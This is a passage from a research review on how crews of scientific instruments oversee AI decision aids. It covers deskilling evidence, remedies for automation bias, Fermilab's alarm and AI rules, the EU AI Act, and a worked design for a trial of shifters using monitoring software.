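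A longer Japanese study also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients from three years at one hospital, which had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the result but notes that the study team included developers of the software.

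Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, object that examinations without AI found more advanced growths and cancers, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it, and attributes the difference to chance or unmeasured differences between patients. The objection is worth investigating, but it concerns what doctors miss while using AI and is not evidence that their unaided skill declined.

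In July 2026, Lenharo reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* evidence that deskilling was starting to happen in medicine. That claim is too strong for colonoscopy, since the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no deskilling. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes more cautiously that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

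### What an accelerator's records could show

Instrument crews could measure the effect better than the clinics did, because an accelerator's control system can record every setting and the resulting beam, and its log can record who was on shift. Researchers have used the LCLS log to find differences between how novices and experts describe tuning, but nobody has used it to compare operators' unaided tuning before and after software took over some of the work.

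A simple measure of skill would be how many minutes an operator needs, tuning by hand, to reach a set fraction of the best brightness recently achieved in the same configuration. The facility would have to collect it before introducing the software and keep collecting it afterwards, in sessions with the software off. Those sessions should follow a schedule, because if crews turn the software off only when the machine is performing poorly, the unaided sessions will be the hardest ones and the operators will seem to have lost skill even if they haven't.

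The Polish study lacked a clinic that never received AI, which would have shown what the suspension of screening did by itself. A facility could include a comparable crew that does not yet have the software and calculate

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}})_{\text{with software}} - (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}})_{\text{without software}}$$

where $T$ is the average unaided tuning time. Suppose the crew with the software goes from 30 minutes to 38, and the other crew from 30 to 34 because the machine has become harder to tune. The software then accounts for four of the eight extra minutes, provided that the machine changed equally for both crews.

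Tuning times vary, so this would require many sessions. If the times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the sessions are independent, a facility would need about 800 sessions from each crew in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a four-minute effect, or about 125 for a ten-minute effect. Comparing each operator with their own earlier record would reduce these numbers.

The same records could help separate the loss of awareness, skill and vigilance. An operator who has lost only awareness should be slow after a sudden take-over but as fast as before when starting a shift by hand with time to prepare. An operator who has lost skill should be slow in both cases. To test vigilance, the facility could measure how long operators take to notice a fault.

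The best measure of shifters' own skill would be the share of planted faults they find without seeing the software's verdicts. The number of histograms they reject would be a worse measure because, like the adenoma detection rate, it depends partly on how many real problems there are to find.

A before-and-after comparison cannot include operators who have always worked with the software, the later generation in Bainbridge's argument. A facility could instead compare their unaided tuning after a year on the job with that of earlier recruits at the same stage. It would have to record the earlier recruits' performance while they still tune by hand, before the software is in routine use.

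## Which designs and rules improve shared decisions?

One crew may follow its software too readily while another overrules it too often, and a remedy for the first problem can worsen the second. Most remedies change how often people agree with the machine, but they improve decisions only if people reject more of its wrong answers without rejecting many more of its right ones. A useful trial therefore has to report both rates. Trials so far have mostly tested students, online workers and clinicians, and none appears to have tested the crew of a scientific instrument.

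### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's cannot simply copy the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 online participants who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some recorded their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to click to see it or wait for it to appear. Together, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, although they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

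A later test with professionals found a more serious drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's findings. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them defend it.

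Whether recording a judgement first improves decisions depends on how often the machine is right. In an invented example, an aid is right in 930 of 1,000 cases. Recording a judgement first cuts the share of wrong advice that operators accept from 40% to 20%, but raises the share of right advice they reject from 5% to 10%. The operators avoid 14 errors and make about 47 new ones. The remedy therefore suits aids that are often wrong, or whose rare mistakes have very serious consequences. It suits tasks like the dot and face experiments poorly, because people there already gave a good aid too little weight.

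Shifters also cannot record their own judgment before seeing the software's output if an alarm is their only reason to look, as with a klystron that no one was watching. When they can record one first, such as by marking a histogram before the software's label appears, the facility also gets a continuous record of how well they judge without help.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms, which indicate how likely a signal is instead of giving a yes-or-no warning. Participants steered in a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated the likelihood of a signal with colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and gave them information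 they used in their decisions, without necessarily adding to the demands on their attention.

A second alarm level can be very useful when faults are rare. In the earlier example, with one fault in 200 periods, the machine raised 1,090 alarms in 20,000 periods, and only 9% were true. Developers could add a stricter threshold for a red alarm and show readings between the two thresholds in amber. If the machine's readings follow bell curves, the alarms would divide as follows.

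| Alarm | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 61 | 27 | 70% |
| Amber | 34 | 968 | 3% |
| Both together | 95 | 995 | 9% |

The crew can now treat a red alarm as probably real and look at amber ones when time allows. But the machine is no more sensitive than before, and a busy crew may stop looking at amber alarms, which signal a third of the faults.

Graded information gave little help to people who already had the evidence in front of them, as in the dots and radiology experiments. This is probably because a graded alarm helps people decide where to look, which people already looking at the dots did not need to do. If so, graded alarms should help a crew that watches many systems more than a shifter who examines every histogram.

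### Telling operators the aid's error rates

Operators often have to guess how reliable an aid is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling them helps. Seventy people from a Canadian university searched sonar images for naval mines, with and without software that drew a box around suspected mines. Half of the images contained a mine. The software was right on 83% of images throughout, but the mix of false alarms and misses changed. In one block of 100 images it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in another it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. The experimenters told half of the participants about the false-alarm rate before each block.

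Informed participants trusted the software more, and their criterion for saying "mine" stayed nearly the same in both blocks. Uninformed participants said "mine" more readily when the software did. But the information did not significantly improve participants' ability to find mines. Participants were right 84% of the time in their second block without the software, and 81% and 82% of the time with it. If their errors had been independent of the software's, an ideal operator could have reached about 90%. Some errors were probably shared, but participants gained no accuracy from using software that was as accurate as they were.

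The script's wording may have been partly responsible. Participants were told to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were the percentages of images without a mine that produced false alarms. As a share of all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. A facility could easily make the same mistake when describing false alarm rates to operators.

Even when the false-alarm rate is stated correctly, operators also need the base rate to work out how likely an alarm is to be true. In the block with more false alarms, 79% of the alarms were true, but fewer than 2% would have been if only one image in 200 had contained a mine. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing the effect of telling operators the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) instead. That seems the better figure to post in a control room, as long as the facility calculates it from its own recent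 alarms and updates it when the beam or the software changes.

### Showing how the aid reached its answer

Knowing what the aid takes into account might also help operators decide when to follow it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) ran two experiments in which students steered a ship to avoid a collision, with an aid recommending which way to turn. The rules of navigation favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but turning left was sometimes safer.

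In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid's advice took account of the rules as well as safety and efficiency. They followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid did not take account of the rules. They followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. However, the explanation may not have caused these improvements, because the experimenters also changed the aid and compared different groups of students from different studies.

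In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation and half did not. The first group followed 75% of the recommendations and the second followed 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group also followed more of the aid's wrong advice (61% against 51%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

The display may have been too weak a test of transparency. The aid showed a confidence of 65–69% on the hardest problems, where it was right only 59% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was always right. The displayed confidence varied by only 15 points while accuracy varied by 41, so a student who took the numbers at face value would have had little reason to treat the recommendations differently. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency generally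 improved accuracy, so their own result is evidence against this display more than against transparency.

Explaining an individual answer can do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on the sentiment of reviews and on law-school admission questions. People and AI were about equally accurate, so together they had room to do better than either alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, apparently because a fluent reason is persuasive in itself. The pair was no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

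Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations can help when they make an answer much easier to check. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, explanations that made the AI's route quick to verify reduced overreliance.

These results suggest that instrument software should make its output easy for operators to check. If software reports a fault in a cavity, a paragraph explaining its reasoning may persuade the operator without helping them verify the fault. A plot of the measured waveform over the predicted one lets the operator see in seconds whether they differ. An LLM agent could list the physical device behind each channel name in its plan, so that the operator does not have to look them up before approving it.

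### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) repeated their simulated flight task with students held accountable for different things. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

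What crews are accountable for affects how carefully they check plans. A facility that reviews only lost beam time encourages them to approve plans quickly. Reviewing the accuracy of their decisions encourages them to check the plans first. Holding crews accountable for agreeing with the software would presumably be the worst option.

The effect may be weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for their performance checked more and made fewer errors. Professionals may feel accountable without being told, so an extra instruction would add little. It could also make a crew overcautious, since an operator who has to justify every missed fault will call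 experts more often.

### Planted faults

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports respond with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a weapon or other banned item to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test and whether they passed.

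Planted cases give operators practice and feedback that real faults are too rare to provide, and they give the facility a record with known right answers. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) supports using them for practice. Short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets in the following period, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The researchers attributed the misses mainly to a shift in criterion, meaning that volunteers became less ready to say "yes" when targets were rare. People who say "yes" more readily find more faults but also raise more false alarms.

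The main danger of planting faults in an instrument is contaminating the science. LIGO's blind injection in 2010 led researchers to spend months working on a false signal. A fault planted to test a shifter can be far less disruptive, because the software can add it to a copy of the histogram on the screen and leave the recorded data alone. Planted faults can also show operators an aid failing, an experience that made people check more in the space-capsule simulation. However, developers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

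### Dividing the work

A facility can avoid some of these difficulties by dividing cases between the person and the machine. The prototype intended for LHCb, for example, sends only doubtful histograms to a shifter. The best field evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported early results from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to standard screening or to a system in which AI scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.

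Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The difference in detection was at the edge of what chance could explain, but the reduction in readings was large and certain. The radiologists also saw the AI's score and its marks on the images, so the trial did not isolate the effect of dividing the work.

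The arrangement had a person review every examination. A detector group that lets software pass histograms that no one looks at removes that safeguard, so it needs the periodic checks mentioned earlier. If shifters inspect a random 2% of 10,000 passed histograms and find no faults in those 200, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 histograms. A small audit is therefore more likely to catch a program that passes many faulty histograms than one that passes a few.

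### Alarm rules and AI plans at Fermilab

Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, is replacing an accelerator control system that dates from the early 1980s. Its unusually detailed human-factors guide, *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025; posted online in 2026), sets rules for everything from colours to alarms and puts the needs of control-room operators ahead of those of engineers and physicists.

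An alarm should sound only for an abnormal condition that needs timely action, and the operator must have a defined response and enough time to carry it out. The message must begin in plain language, followed by any error codes, and identify the data that triggered the alarm. If the operator has a deadline, the alarm must show a live countdown. The display should also indicate whether its data are current, because a frozen reading looks much like a normal one. Real operators must test any alarm system in a live simulation of abnormal conditions before it goes into service.

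Two of the guide's other rules directly concern checking a decision aid. Any indicator that summarises several readings must let the user open those readings, so that checking it takes little effort. Control actions with severe consequences need a separate confirmation step. The guide leaves ranking alarms by priority to a later revision, although ranking may matter most when dozens of alarms sound at once.

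In *Bridging the Gap Between Modern UX Design and Particle Accelerator Control Room*, the same team (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it developed the guidance. It began with a study lasting several months, in which 15 operators explained their work and demonstrated tasks on a shared screen, and then spent a year interviewing other staff. The team recommends involving operators from the beginning, partly because people who know the old displays well may otherwise resist new ones. The interviews revealed problems that an outsider would probably miss. For example, weather changes how some magnets bend the beam, but operators can't measure the effect directly and have to infer it from the daily forecast posted in the control room. Drawing on this knowledge makes the rules relevant to the job, but the team reports no measured effect of any of the alarm rules on operators' decisions.

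Fermilab's present control system manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings, and detects anomalies mainly by fixed thresholds. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's plan for AI, recommends that the department responsible for the machine sign off on a model before it goes into production. Every automation needs a primary and a secondary owner who maintain it and respond to problems. Software should compare live data with the model's training data, and operators should be able to pause the model. More advanced models would have adjustable levels of autonomy. The plan also warns against running automations that interfere with each other at the same time.

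Miceli and colleagues want staff to treat all output from large language models as suggestions that need human oversight and testing, and to put any code a model writes through version control and peer review. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of checking that people often do badly. The monitoring tools would show a crew that a model has drifted, information that operators in most experiments lacked. They would not show that operators had stopped reading the model's suggestions before accepting them, so the laboratory would have to measure the operators and the model together to find that out.

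### Help in a simulated chemical plant

Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant come closer to testing such designs. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, who dealt with three failures in a plant with 80 possible alarms. They worked in four groups. The first had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI advice as well.

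People without prioritised alarms responded more slowly, opened more screens than they needed and chose which alarm to tackle by trial and error. Priorities did not solve the problem completely. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. One participant also shut down the plant by accident because the emergency button was the same blue as the button that closed the window.

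Many participants who had AI advice preferred the on-screen procedures and used the AI only when time was short. When the two seemed to conflict, they stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues attribute this partly to redundant information that participants misread as contradictory. Software that recommends a step should therefore show where that step belongs in the procedure the crew already follows.

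Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared on-screen procedures with and without AI decision support in 47 participants. Those with the AI responded faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups, but participants with the AI were less aware of the situation and performed worse overall.

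The paper's abstract lists increased situational awareness as a benefit, but this contradicts the paper's own group comparison. The overall performance score is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it by recovery time, which was shorter with the AI, but later describes it as a measure of how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The safest reading is that the advice saved time and effort but did not improve the outcome.

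Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, report physical measurements from 41 participants. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were smaller in the group with the AI, while pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The analysis seems to treat each person's three scenarios as coming from different people, which would overstate the statistical certainty. Lower effort is also not clearly a benefit, because operators who stop checking the AI's advice work less hard too.

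### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

Many instrument aids fall outside these duties. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A neural network that a collaboration builds to check its own detector fits that description. A commercial language model adapted for a control room may not, because its developer did not make it only for research. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products or had one of the uses on the Act's list. That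 list includes running electricity and water supplies but not running a telescope. An accelerator that treats patients is a medical device, so it could be covered.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

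Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because many of Manzey's participants accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check. A research facility that wants to follow Article 14 voluntarily would do better to measure how often its operators catch the system's mistakes.

### A trial for one instrument

Suppose a detector group wants to know whether its shifters should see the software's verdict on each window of monitoring data. About one window in 200 contains a fault. The group needs to measure how well shifters alone, the software alone, and shifters with the software perform on the same data.

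To build a test set, the detector group can start with recorded data that experts have checked carefully and plant faults in it. In the mine experiment, the developers measured the noise in each sonar image, applied the same noise to an ideal image of a mine and inserted the result. The group can do this with the shapes of past faults, including slow drifts and slightly weak channels as well as dead regions. If several shifters flag a window with no planted fault, an expert should look at it again, because the original check may have missed a real one.

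Thirty shifters each judge 2,000 windows alone and 2,000 with the software, at about five seconds a window. Half of them use the software first. Each set of windows goes to one shifter who has the software and one who doesn't, so an unusually easy set cannot favour either condition. The trial takes about 170 hours of shifters' time, or 21 eight-hour shifts. In each condition, the shifters judge 60,000 windows, of which 300 are faulty. If half the windows were faulty, 600 per condition would be enough, but people would probably miss far fewer faults than they do on a real shift.

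Before the trial, the group has to decide how serious each mistake is. Let it count a missed fault as 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The total loss is then

$$L = 30 \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

The results below are invented.

| | Faults found (of 300) | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifters alone | 210 | 597 | 3,297 |
| Software alone | 240 | 1,194 | 2,994 |
| Shifters with software | 246 | 480 | 2,100 |

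An operator and the software together do better than either alone. Most of their advantage over the software alone comes from dismissing false alarms, since the six extra faults they found could easily be due to chance.

The group should then separate the faults that the software flagged from the 60 it missed. Suppose shifters found 36 of those 60 when working alone, but only 18 when using the software. The lack of a flag has made them overlook faults they would otherwise have seen, and the good overall result does not show this.

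One remedy is to have shifters judge before they see the software's verdict, then investigate anything that they or the software flagged. If they judge as well as they did alone, this catches 276 faults, but it raises about 1,779 false alarms if the two sets of false alarms are independent. The resulting loss is 2,499, which is higher than when shifters see the verdict first. Judging first would be better if a miss were more than about 43 times as bad as a false alarm. To choose between the two designs, the group had to measure all three conditions and agree on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

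A three-hour session cannot show what happens after months of use. Once the software is in service, the group can plant about one fault per shift in the displayed copy of the data and tell the crew that such tests occur, but not when. With one-minute windows, a shift has two or three real faults on average, so one planted fault raises the base rate only moderately. Three shifts a day would produce about 90 tests a month. After a little over three months, the group would have enough tests to compare with an earlier period of the same length and would probably notice a fall in detection from 80% to 70%. The group should begin a new count after a major update to the software or the detector.
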